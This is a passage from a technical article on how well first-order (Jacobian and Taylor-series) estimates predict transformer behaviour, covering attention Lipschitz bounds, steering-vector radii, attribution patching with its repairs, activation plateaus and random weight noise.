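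Attention applies a softmax to products of vectors and then multiplies the result by vectors again, and nothing limits the size of those vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention therefore has no global Lipschitz constant. They consider a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are then zero, so it attends equally to every token. The derivative of its output with respect to its own vector contains the variance of all the tokens' vectors, which can be arbitrarily large.

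The smallest version has three tokens with one number each: s, −s and 0. Every weight matrix is 1. The derivative for the third token is 2s²/3 + 1/3.

| s | Derivative | Change of 0.01: linear | Exact | Change of 0.1: linear | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 67 | 58 | 667 | 100 |

The output is an average of the values, so here it can never exceed s. The derivative grows as s², so as s grows, the output reaches this ceiling after a smaller change, and the linear estimate's radius of validity shrinks roughly as 1/s. A very large attention derivative may therefore mean that the linear estimate holds only for tiny changes.

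Kim and colleagues also proposed a replacement that does have a Lipschitz constant for texts of a fixed length. It transforms two tokens' vectors with the same matrix and scores the pair by the squared distance between the results. They tested it on predicting text one character at a time, with a fixed learning rate. Standard transformers did best with eight layers, reaching a test loss of 1.017, and became unstable beyond ten. The replacement reached 1.008 with twelve layers, but with two layers it was worse than the standard transformer, at 1.168 against 1.061. A stricter version, which divides the attention output by its Lipschitz bound so that it can never expand a change, needed 16 layers to reach 1.029. In these small models, the constraint somewhat reduced accuracy at a given depth, and adding layers made up most of the difference.

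### Bounds when the inputs are limited

Normalisation keeps the vectors that enter attention within a fixed distance of zero, so a bound only has to hold there. For attention in which each token sees only itself and earlier tokens, as in language models that generate text, Castin and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 · ‖W‖ · √(‖B‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

where n is the number of tokens, R is the largest length a token's vector can have, and ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest singular value. The bound grows as the square root of the number of tokens and roughly as the square of their length.

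If both matrix norms are 1, an illustrative value, and n is 100, the bound is about 25 when R = 1. It rises to about 4,200 when R = 15.5, which is about the average length they found at one layer of BERT, an older language model.

They then used power iteration to measure the actual local stretch of attention layers on passages of at most 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, the stretch grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens, so a passage 16 times longer doubled it, whereas worst-case growth would quadruple it. They also constructed artificial inputs for which the stretch grew at the worst-case rate, so the square root in the bound is correct for some inputs. In pretrained GPT-2, however, the stretch sometimes grew faster than the square root of the number of tokens, apparently because the vectors entering its attention layers also got larger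 in longer passages.

Jaca and colleagues found growth close to the square root in their more recent model, which they consider consistent with the non-linearity of the routing term. The carrying term alone could produce the same growth if many tokens attend to the same few, and their measurement does not distinguish between these explanations.

The survey *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) covers several bounds of this kind, all of which depend on restricting the input. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction is harmless in practice because a model has a finite set of possible inputs. This establishes that a bound exists, but Kim and colleagues had already pointed out that knowing a function is Lipschitz helps little when the constant may be enormous.

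### Why worst-case bounds predict little

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable, so researchers usually multiply the bounds of its parts to get an upper bound. As an illustration, a bound of 2 per layer over 32 layers allows a change to grow by a factor of 2³², or about 4.3 × 10⁹, while a typical gain of 1.1 per layer would make it grow by a factor of about 21.

The product of the layers' bounds is usually far too large because it assumes that each layer receives the change in the direction it stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles a vector's first entry and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a change, so the product of their bounds is 4, but together they leave every change as it was. Power iteration on the whole stack of layers avoids this error by finding the most that the layers together can stretch a small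 change at a given input. This is still the stretch in the worst direction. For one known small change, a single forward-mode pass computes how much the layers stretch that change.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to make the bound small. They limited the largest singular value of every weight matrix throughout training, modified attention and the residual connections, and removed normalisation of the activations. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same kind. To match the ordinary model, they had to relax the constraints until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

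A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to rule out anything that could happen in a computer. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the constrained model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. So the constraint did change the network's behaviour, but the bound failed to describe the result.

Simpler networks can perform well with small bounds. Newhouse and colleagues trained an image classifier without attention, with a bound of 15.2, that matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,619. It also kept more of its accuracy when they altered the images to fool it. Their smallest transformer, with two million parameters, reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2. Nobody has shown that a large language model can perform well with a small bound, and the 145-million-parameter result suggests that such a bound would greatly reduce its performance.

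Worst-case bounds are more useful than typical gains when someone is searching for an input that breaks a model. Such a search targets the directions that random changes miss, and typical gains don't account for those directions. A worst-case bound covers them, though it is informative only if it is small enough.

### What happens to a small change in a trained model

Jaca and colleagues followed actual changes through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,536 numbers per token. They repeated this part of the work on Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and got qualitatively the same results.

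They first examined the feed-forward and attention blocks separately. For the feed-forward blocks, they computed the full Jacobian at each token. The attention Jacobian for a whole text is too large to store, so they estimated its largest singular value with 50 steps of power iteration. The largest singular value was above 1 in every layer for both types of block, so each block could amplify some changes.

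For the feed-forward blocks, they also computed the average squared stretch of a change in a random direction, which was above 1 in all but the first few layers. A simple formula predicted it well across the network, using only the overall size of the weight matrices and the average squared activations. The formula assumes that cross-terms between hidden units cancel out and that the rows of each matrix have similar lengths. It was least accurate in the second and third layers, where the changes for a few unusual tokens lined up with the direction of greatest stretch. Theorists' methods for random networks therefore worked on a trained one here, at least for an average.

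Next they made small changes to one token's vector at the input and measured the size of the disturbance after each layer. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. The disturbance would have kept growing if every layer had stretched it as much as that layer could, so the plateau is direct evidence that the worst cases of successive layers do not occur together.

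They interpret the late shrinkage as the model settling on a next token, but they did not test this explanation. The size of the disturbance is also hard to interpret by itself, because normalisation divides it by the size of the stream. If the stream doubles in size while the disturbance stays the same, the next block receives a change half as large.

The proportional response to small changes mentioned earlier (exponent 0.993 ± 0.007) comes from the plateau. As the product of Jacobians predicts, 28 layers of non-linear operations can still respond linearly to a small enough change. The rounding floor was about 0.0005, which matches the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers in the range where most activations lay.

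The exponent is only a partial test of linearity because it describes only how the disturbance's length changes. When the initial change doubles, the disturbance could double in length but also turn in a different direction, and the direction determines which logits move. The constant in the fit is reportedly consistent in magnitude with the Jacobians of the individual blocks, but this also compares only sizes. A stricter test would compute the predicted vector with a forward-mode pass and subtract it from the actual one. If the linear estimate is sound, halving the initial change should cut that error to about a quarter or less, until rounding error dominates.

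The changes were also tiny. In their experiments on generated text, where a hidden difference can eventually change a token and make two texts diverge, they used initial changes of length 0.00035 or 0.0004, which they place within the linear range. Spread evenly over 1,536 numbers, a change of 0.0004 moves each by about 10⁻⁵. Swapping a word moves the vector much further, as do the changes researchers make to activations to steer a model. The result establishes that a linear range exists in two small models, but not whether it is wide enough for the changes people want to make.

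### Reproducing an output is different from predicting a change

The Jacobian approach is approximate for any change of finite size. Some researchers have looked for exact ways to write a transformer in simpler terms.

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden uses the fact that each operation in many transformers has the form A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. For attention, A(x) contains the attention weights; for RMSNorm, it divides by S; and for a gated unit, it contains the gate's value. Golden runs the model once, freezes every A(x) at the value it took, and computes the Jacobian of the resulting linear function with automatic differentiation. This gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and adding the products gives the model's final vector before the unembedding.

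The reproduction is exact apart from rounding, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Golden obtained it for several families of models, the largest being Qwen 3 14B. A few directions account for most of what the matrices do. In a prompt about a bridge, the leading input directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the leading output directions corresponded to plausible next words.

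But Golden writes that the frozen matrices are accurate only at the input where he computed them, and that the correct matrices a short distance away would be extremely different. The frozen matrices therefore do not predict the response to a changed input.

The reason is visible in a single SiLU unit. At an input of 2, its output is 1.762. Freezing the logistic factor at 0.881 gives a linear map that reproduces this output exactly, since 0.881 × 2 = 1.762. But if the input rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, while the frozen map predicts a rise of only 0.088. The ordinary derivative at 2, which is 1.091, correctly predicts the rise of 0.109, but multiplying it by the input gives 2.182 instead of the actual output of 1.762.

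The errors are larger in the other parts of the network. Freezing attention keeps the carrying term but drops the routing term. In the three-token example with s = 10, the frozen map has a slope of 1/3, while the true slope is 67. With RMSNorm frozen, doubling the input vector doubles the output, though the true output stays the same.

Exact reproduction at one input is also easy. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y, but it contains no information about the model beyond that one pair. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own operations and have directions that people can make sense of, so the case for them depends on interpretation.

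Golden suggests that accuracy nearby matters less for language models, because real inputs are words and no prompt lies a short distance from another. This is a fair point about prompts, but activations can change by any amount, and predicting the effect of a different word still requires a new set of matrices. He also reports pilot experiments that applied a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to the vectors of unrelated prompts. Three models then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in their continuations. This shows that the matrices carry usable content, but he did not predict the size of the effect and compare it with the result.

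In *Jet Expansions*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a method closer to perturbation theory. They write the model's computation as a sum of chosen paths plus an explicit remainder. A path goes through some blocks and skips the others via the residual connections.

If every block were linear, the sum over all paths would be exact. For example, two blocks that multiply their inputs by 0.1 and 0.2, each with a residual connection, turn 1 into 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32. The four paths contribute 1 for skipping both blocks, 0.1 and 0.2 for going through only one, and 0.02 for going through both. The number of paths doubles with every block, so 32 blocks have 4.3 billion paths, and people can examine only a few.

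When the blocks are non-linear, the paths interact. Chen and colleagues handle this with jets, which are Taylor series cut off after order k. They replace each block's response to several components of the residual stream with a weighted average of expansions around the separate components. They do this block by block and collect the leftover error in a remainder term, without which the decomposition would not be exact.

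They show that the error for a single block is of order r^(k+1) when r is small enough, where r measures how far the components are from acting separately. This gives the rate at which the error falls as r shrinks, but not the constant factor. It also doesn't establish that r is small in a trained model, where a block may receive several large components at once.

The remainder can be noticeable even in a simple case. Suppose a SiLU unit receives the sum of two components, 2 and 1. Its true output is 2.858. A first-order expansion around 2 gives 2.852, and one around 1 gives 2.586. Their equally weighted average is 2.719, which leaves a remainder of 0.138, about 5% of the true output. Later blocks act on that error as they would on any other change to the stream.

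Chen and colleagues could still use the shortest of the chosen paths to find pairs of successive tokens that a model favours, without running it on any text. They compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained to avoid harmful replies. The total weight on toxic pairs fell only from 0.102 to 0.093, while the score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell from 21.25 to 0. On the prompts most likely to provoke toxic text, the rate of toxic output fell only from 88% to 84%.

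They conclude that the extra training mostly masked toxic continuations and left the underlying knowledge in place. The results on the hardest prompts fit that conclusion. The short paths are limited as predictors of behaviour, though, since the weight on toxic pairs barely moved while one measure of behaviour dropped to zero. The change that stopped the chat model from producing toxic text on ToxiGen is probably in the longer paths or the remainder.

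## How far the linear estimate holds when activations are changed

People steer a language model by adding a steering vector to its residual stream activations as it runs. They often assume that doubling the vector's length doubles its effect. *Chaos in reason* found such a proportional response for changes of length about 0.0004, but steering uses much larger changes. Three derivatives along the vector's direction give a rough estimate of how far the proportional range extends.

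### A formula for the largest push

1. Choose an input, a layer, a direction v, and a quantity to predict, such as the loss or the logit margin.
2. Compute the first three derivatives of that quantity as the activation moves along v. Call them a, b and c.
3. Set a tolerance t, the largest acceptable error as a fraction of the linear effect.
4. Solve for the largest push s that meets the tolerance.
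5. Add v to the activation at several strengths, run the model each time, and compare the results with the prediction.

A push of s changes the quantity by as + bs²/2 + cs³/6 plus higher terms, and the linear estimate keeps only as. In the worst case the quadratic and cubic terms have the same sign and add up. Setting their combined size equal to t|a|s and dividing by s gives

|b|s/2 + |c|s²/6 = t|a|

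The positive solution is s = (√(9b² + 24t|a||c|) − 3|b|) / (2|c|), or 2t|a|/|b| if c is zero.

Suppose a = 1, b = 4, c = 12 and t = 0.5. The equation becomes 2s + 2s² = 0.5, so s is about 0.21. At that push, the linear term is 0.207, the quadratic term is 0.086 and the cubic term is 0.018, so the corrections add up to half the linear effect. A tolerance of 0.1 reduces the radius to about 0.05. At a push of 1, the linear estimate is 1, while the three terms add up to 5.

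The formula can underestimate how large a push the tolerance allows. If c were −12, the corrections would partly cancel and stay within the tolerance up to a push of about 1.21, but the formula would still give 0.21 because it does not account for signs.

The formula can also allow too large a push, because it doesn't bound the terms beyond the cubic. In the two-token example from the first section, with a starting margin of 4 and t = 0.5, it allows the margin to be pushed down by 0.83. At that push the actual error is 52% of the linear effect, slightly over the tolerance. The excess is small for a logistic curve, but it could be any size for another function.

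Guaranteeing a radius within which the linear estimate holds requires an upper bound on the curvature along the whole change in activations, and such bounds are loose. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) derived one from the weights of a pretrained model. It was about 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling, so a first-order radius based on it would be shorter by the same factor. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead measured the curvature at three points along each change to estimate how fast it varied. The resulting limit on the terms beyond the quadratic held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, so it is useful but not guaranteed.

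### Tests on steering directions

The formula comes from *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, the LessWrong post mentioned earlier. Its author tested it on eight models with between 130 million and three billion parameters, six of them transformers. The tests used 120 inputs per model and seven methods of finding directions, with random directions for comparison. For each direction and input, the author compared the radius given by the formula with the largest push at which the model's measured response was still linear.

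The correlation between predicted and measured radii ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across the models, counting only the examples where the measurement could resolve a radius. So the formula is moderately good at distinguishing directions with a long linear range from those with a short one. The correlation does not show that the predicted radii are the right size, because a formula that made every radius ten times too long would give the same correlation.

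Steering papers commonly use a push of 1, which adds the vector at its original length. At that push, the linear estimate failed on 52% to 100% of inputs across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with a median of 92%. A count covering all eight models gave a median of 89.2%. Failure here means that the effect was out of proportion to the push, and steering may still have produced the desired behaviour. A push of 1 is also a larger change for methods that produce longer vectors. Doubling the length of v halves the radius, so the estimate will fail more often for those methods at the same nominal push.

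Using the formula to set the size of the push worked badly on SAEBench-Unlearning, a benchmark in which a model must lose some dangerous knowledge while keeping its general abilities. The standard method pushes along ten directions with a large fixed multiplier. Replacing this multiplier with the formula's radius removed less of the knowledge, and general ability fell below the benchmark's minimum at every tolerance tried. The successful fixed push was 3.1 times the formula's radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. Unlearning has to override what the model knows, so there is little reason to expect the best push to lie in the linear range. The post does not explain why the smaller pushes did more damage to general ability.

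A test on personality traits went better, but the result depended on the judge. The test compared the formula's push with the strongest fixed push on 45 prompts. The formula's push scored higher on both effect and coherence for 37 prompts when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, but for only 21 when a small Mistral model was the judge.

This is one author's work, with public code but apparently no formal paper, and nobody seems to have repeated the steering experiments. The closest independent evidence is Zhang and Wang's work on patching, described below, which tests the same Taylor-series reasoning.

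The radius within which the linear estimate holds also varies sharply with direction. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured the second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector, in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest they found. They used only 40 Lanczos steps, which cannot resolve very small eigenvalues, so the true ratios are probably larger. Only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lay along the 15 directions of highest curvature. But if 2% lay along directions with 1,000 times the curvature of the rest, that 2% would supply about 95% of the curvature along the vector, so a slight error in estimating the vector could change its radius a great deal.

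Taking several small steps can produce a large change even when the linear estimate holds only over a short radius. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used derivatives to find the activation change that switches a verb's form, such as "run" to "runs", while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. They show that the best direction remains accurate over a wider range than the estimate of how much the output will change. So they take a step, update the calculation at the new activation, and step again. Compared with individual steering methods, this reduced the disturbance to unrelated predictions by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2 Small and 1.8 to 3.6 in the early and middle layers of two eight-billion-parameter models. For the larger models, they saved compute by keeping the original Jacobian throughout. Stepping in this way is a good method of control, but it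 doesn't predict the final result from the starting point alone.

Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the size of the push. A steering vector is often the average difference between the activations on two sets of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that such vectors are less reliable when the individual differences point in different directions. In that case, no single direction represents the behaviour well.

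### Attribution patching

Researchers also need to predict the effect of changing activations when they look for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. The standard test is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures the change in output. In an example from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), one prompt names the city Barcelona and asks for the country, and a second prompt names Beijing instead. To test one neuron, we run the Barcelona prompt, replace that neuron's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, recompute everything after it, and see how much less likely "Spain" becomes.

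Suppose we replace an activation a with a + δ and measure a quantity M. The true effect of the replacement is M(a + δ) − M(a). Measuring this effect takes a separate forward pass for each component, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, reads a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with the first-order estimate

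∇M · δ

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the activation. Two forward passes supply every δ, and one backward pass supplies every gradient, so the whole model takes about as much work as testing a few neurons directly. In the terms of the radius formula, this is the linear estimate for a push of 1 along δ. The two prompts determine δ, so researchers cannot make the push smaller to keep the estimate accurate.

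The push is often too large for the linear estimate to be accurate. In the LessWrong post's tests on three model families, attribution patching captured only 23% to 47% of the true effect at a push of 1. Zhang and Wang looked at the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task, and found that the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

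### Why attribution patching fails, and the repairs

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, where a token puts nearly all or nearly none of its attention on another token, so the gradient of the softmax is close to zero. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for α = 0.001. That rise lifts the weight from 0.001 to about 0.5, but the linear estimate of the increase is 0.007.

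Their repair recomputes the attention weights exactly with the replacement activation, then uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In this example, it would start from the correct rise of 0.5. Applying it to the whole model takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other situation is cancellation, where a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the linear estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. In two of the worst cases that Kramár and colleagues examined, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the size of the total.

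To find such components, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, repeat the estimate, and average the absolute values. In a ten-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, this would raise the estimate in the example from 0.0025 to about 0.11. That is more than twice the true effect, but large enough for someone to notice the component and test it directly. The procedure takes one backward pass per layer. With both repairs, the method is called AtP*.

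Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the whole later network responds. They found that the curvature of M was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. These results are evidence against relying on local curvature, but they do not directly test AtP*, which recomputes attention exactly. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their main comparison.

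One way to improve the linear estimate is to add the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of M with respect to the patched activation. This takes one Hessian-vector product per component. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at several points between the original activation and its replacement. The reason for averaging, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), is that a single gradient underestimates the effect of even an important component if M is locally flat at the starting point.

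In the earlier two-token example, lowering the margin from 4 to 0 cut the first token's probability by 0.482, while the first-order estimate was 0.071. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.207. Averaging the slopes at margins of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and multiplying by the change of 4 gives 0.483.

Zhang and Wang also combined the approaches by dividing the change into five steps and applying the second-order correction at each step. The table gives the errors, measured as above. In the names task, the model must identify which of two people receives something. In the facts task, it completes a factual statement.

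| Model and task | First order | Second order | Second order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too slow to run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too slow to run |

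In Pythia-410M, the second-order term more than doubled the error on the names task. The second-order term can also increase the error with two tokens. Raising the margin from −2 to 4 increases the first token's probability by 0.86. The linear estimate of this increase is 0.63, but adding the second-order term gives 2.07, because the probability curve bends upwards at the start and flattens later.

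The results on facts are harder to explain. With enough steps, integrated gradients along a component's own change must converge to the true effect, yet ten steps were barely more accurate than one step. The tests replaced a word with a random token, so the changes in activations may have been large, and M may have changed sharply between the sampled points. Zhang and Wang do not establish whether this is the cause.

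These methods also need different amounts of compute. Averaging along each attention head's own change requires a separate set of gradients for every head, which by one estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models of eight billion parameters or more. A version that needs less compute blends the two prompts' input embeddings and computes the gradients for all components at each blend. But the components' activations then change together as the input changes, so the result is not guaranteed to converge to the effect of patching one component alone.

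To decide which estimates need correcting, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. This ratio is |b|/(2|a|), the quadratic part of the radius formula at a push of 1. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that inaccurate. On GPT-2's names task, correcting only the components flagged at a cutoff of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the compute.

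Measuring a few components exactly can also help correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a single prompt had the same sign. They patched a sample of neurons, took the median error, and added it to the estimates for the neurons they had not patched. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

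They also tried reusing corrections from earlier prompts to improve estimates of each attention head's average effect. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual questions, but raised it by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because the heads had been measured on prompts where their estimates were unusually large. Such corrections therefore need to be checked on each new task.

### Correct rankings and correct sizes

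Much of the evidence for attribution patching concerns only how it ranks components, and an estimate that halved every effect would still rank them correctly. Kramár and colleagues ranked components in models of up to 12 billion parameters, then patched them one by one, starting with the highest ranked. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, and AtP* did even better. They state that they did not test whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

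*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, builds small circuits from the connections that a method ranks highest and measures how well those circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Attribution patching with averaged gradients scored between 0.98 and 3.20 in eleven comparisons, where 1 means matching the full model on average. Zhang, Zheng and Wang's results also show that a method can rank effects well even when it gets their sizes wrong. Their correction substantially reduced the errors on single prompts, but the uncorrected method already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

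The linear estimate can also rank components in the wrong order. Zhang and Wang describe an attention head in GPT-2 that ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Over all heads, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between estimated and true effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 across their tests. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in models that control robots. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) was 0.97 in one model and 0.10 in another, so a good result in one model does not show that the estimate will be reliable in others.

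A sensible procedure is to rank components with attribution patching and then patch the top ones to measure their true effects. This exposes components that the estimate overrated, but it misses important ones that the estimate ranked too low. To look for those, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper bound on the size of any missed effect. They recommend attribution patching mainly for small components, such as neurons and attention heads. Replacing a whole layer is a larger change, and there are few enough layers to test each one directly.

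### Activation plateaus

A model's activations on ordinary text often lie in regions where moderate changes to them have almost no effect on the output. Once the activations cross the boundary of such a region, the output changes quickly. Heimersheim and Mendel described these regions, called activation plateaus, in 2024.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activation just after the first layer from one prompt's to another's and measured the output along the way. The output stayed nearly constant within a region, then changed sharply at the boundary. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of individual gates switched on or off. The boundaries therefore do not correspond to single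 gates, and finding where the nearest gate switches would not locate them.

The width of a plateau depends on how researchers measure it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) pushed activations towards random ones and recorded when the length of the change at layer 11 exceeded 20. Some directions may never reach a fixed threshold like this, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, set a separate threshold for each pair of directions instead of a shared one.

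Researchers rotated an activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the effect near the end of the network. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation whose effect exceeds a set threshold. In six models with 1.7 billion to 9 billion parameters, directions representing candidate features, such as gender or wealth, tended to have smaller plateau-breaking angles than mixtures of two of these directions.

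To quantify this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted an exponent p to the response. If the two directions break the plateau at the same angle, the sine of the angle for an equal mixture is larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). An exponent of 2 therefore means that a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as either direction alone. Random directions gave an exponent of about 2, while the candidate features gave about 2.3, so an equal mixture of features needs a sine about 5% larger. The difference is small, but it appeared in all six models. They suggest that the models suppress interference between features while letting real features through. A quadratic form always has an exponent of 2, so a Hessian at the starting point cannot reproduce the higher exponent.

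Plateaus are compatible with the proportional response to tiny changes reported in *Chaos in reason*. Inside a plateau, the response can be proportional with a very small slope, so the linear estimate correctly predicts that a small push will have very little effect. The estimate fails at the plateau's boundary, and derivatives at the starting point give no general way to locate that boundary.

This is easiest to see with a ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. At inputs of −1 and −8, the output and all its derivatives are zero, so the series is the same at both points and predicts that the output stays at zero however much the input changes. But the output starts to rise after the input increases by 1 from −1, or by 8 from −8.

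Smooth functions have a similar problem. For the two-token model, the radius formula with t = 0.5 gives about 0.79 at margins of both 10 and 20, though the top token changes only after the margin falls by 10 in the first case and 20 in the second. The radius is short because the slope is tiny and changes quickly relative to its size. Lowering the margin from 10 to 5 reduces the probability by only 0.007. The radius is therefore much shorter than the distance at which the probability changes noticeably, and it can't be used to locate the boundary where the top token changes.

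The slope is smaller at a margin of 20 than at 10, so someone who knew the curve was exactly logistic could calculate the distance to the boundary from the slope. For a trained network, nobody knows the curve's shape in advance, and a slope of 2 × 10⁻⁹, the value at a margin of 20, could be lost to rounding error.

Running the model with larger pushes finds the boundary. If a direction crosses the boundary only once, someone can test the midpoint of the range, keep the half that contains the crossing, and repeat. Ten runs narrow the location to about a thousandth of the original range. This works for one direction on one input, but it would take far too long for the billions of activations that attribution patching covers in one calculation.

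## How far the linear estimate holds when weights are changed

Pushing an activation affects one run of a model, but changing the weights affects every text the model reads from then on. People round weights to save memory, delete them, and train them further. If θ stands for the weights and Δθ for the change, the first-order estimate of the change in the logits for an input x is

Δℓ(x) ≈ J(x)Δθ

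where J(x) is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights. As with activations, one forward-mode pass computes the product.

If only one weight matrix changes, by Δ, its output for an input vector a changes by exactly Δa. This affects later layers like any other change to an activation. When several matrices change together, their changes also multiply each other, so the output is non-linear in the weights even if the network contains no non-linear functions. Suppose the input is the number 1, and 32 layers in sequence each multiply by a weight of 1. If we raise every weight by 1%, the linear estimate of the output is 1.32 and the true output is 1.375. If we raise every weight by 10%, the estimate is 4.2 and the true output is 21.1.

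### Random noise in a seven-billion-parameter model

The 89.7% agreement mentioned in the first section comes from *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at six scales and compared the altered model's top tokens with those from the linear estimate. The texts were prompts from Countdown followed by the unaltered model's answers. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

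| Noise scale σ | Changed top tokens that the linear estimate reproduced |
| --- | --- |
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

At σ = 0.001, the scale used in most of the experiments, each weight typically moves by about 0.001 and the whole weight vector moves a distance of about 84. That is large compared with the steps in the Hessian measurements described earlier, some of which had a total length of 10⁻⁴.

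The percentages cover only changed tokens, so they don't count false alarms, where the linear estimate predicts a change that doesn't happen in the real model. They also don't measure errors in the logits. The rows cover different positions, too. Very small noise changes the top token only where two candidates were almost tied, and there the new token is usually the runner-up, which is easy to predict.

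Dufour and colleagues also kept the text fixed, so a changed token never altered the tokens after it. They make no claim about whole answers. If an answer contained ten changed tokens and the errors were independent, an estimate with an 89.7% success rate on each token would get all ten right only about a third of the time.

Agreement falls as the noise grows because the second-order effect grows as σ² and the first-order effect only as σ. With random noise, the first-order effect also averages to zero, since every draw has an equally likely opposite, while the second-order effect averages σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. The two-weight loss from the section on derivatives has a gradient of (1, 2) and a Hessian with trace 5. At σ = 0.1, the typical first-order effect is 0.22 and the average second-order effect is 0.025. At σ = 1, they are 2.2 and 2.5.

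Random noise is a mild test of the linear estimate, because almost all of it lies in directions that barely affect any given logit. A change of the same length along one logit's gradient would have a first-order effect on that logit about 84,000 times larger (the square root of the number of weights). Fine-tuning follows gradients, so the range over which the estimate holds for random noise does not carry over to fine-tuning.

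### The dispute over neural thickets

Dufour and colleagues ran this test to help explain a surprising result in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), which found that adding random noise to the weights of a large pretrained model often improves its performance on a particular task. Gan and Isola measured the probability that a random perturbation raises a task score by at least a margin m, which they call solution density. With noise of scale 0.005, this density rose steadily with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The perturbations also tended to help on some tasks and hurt on others.

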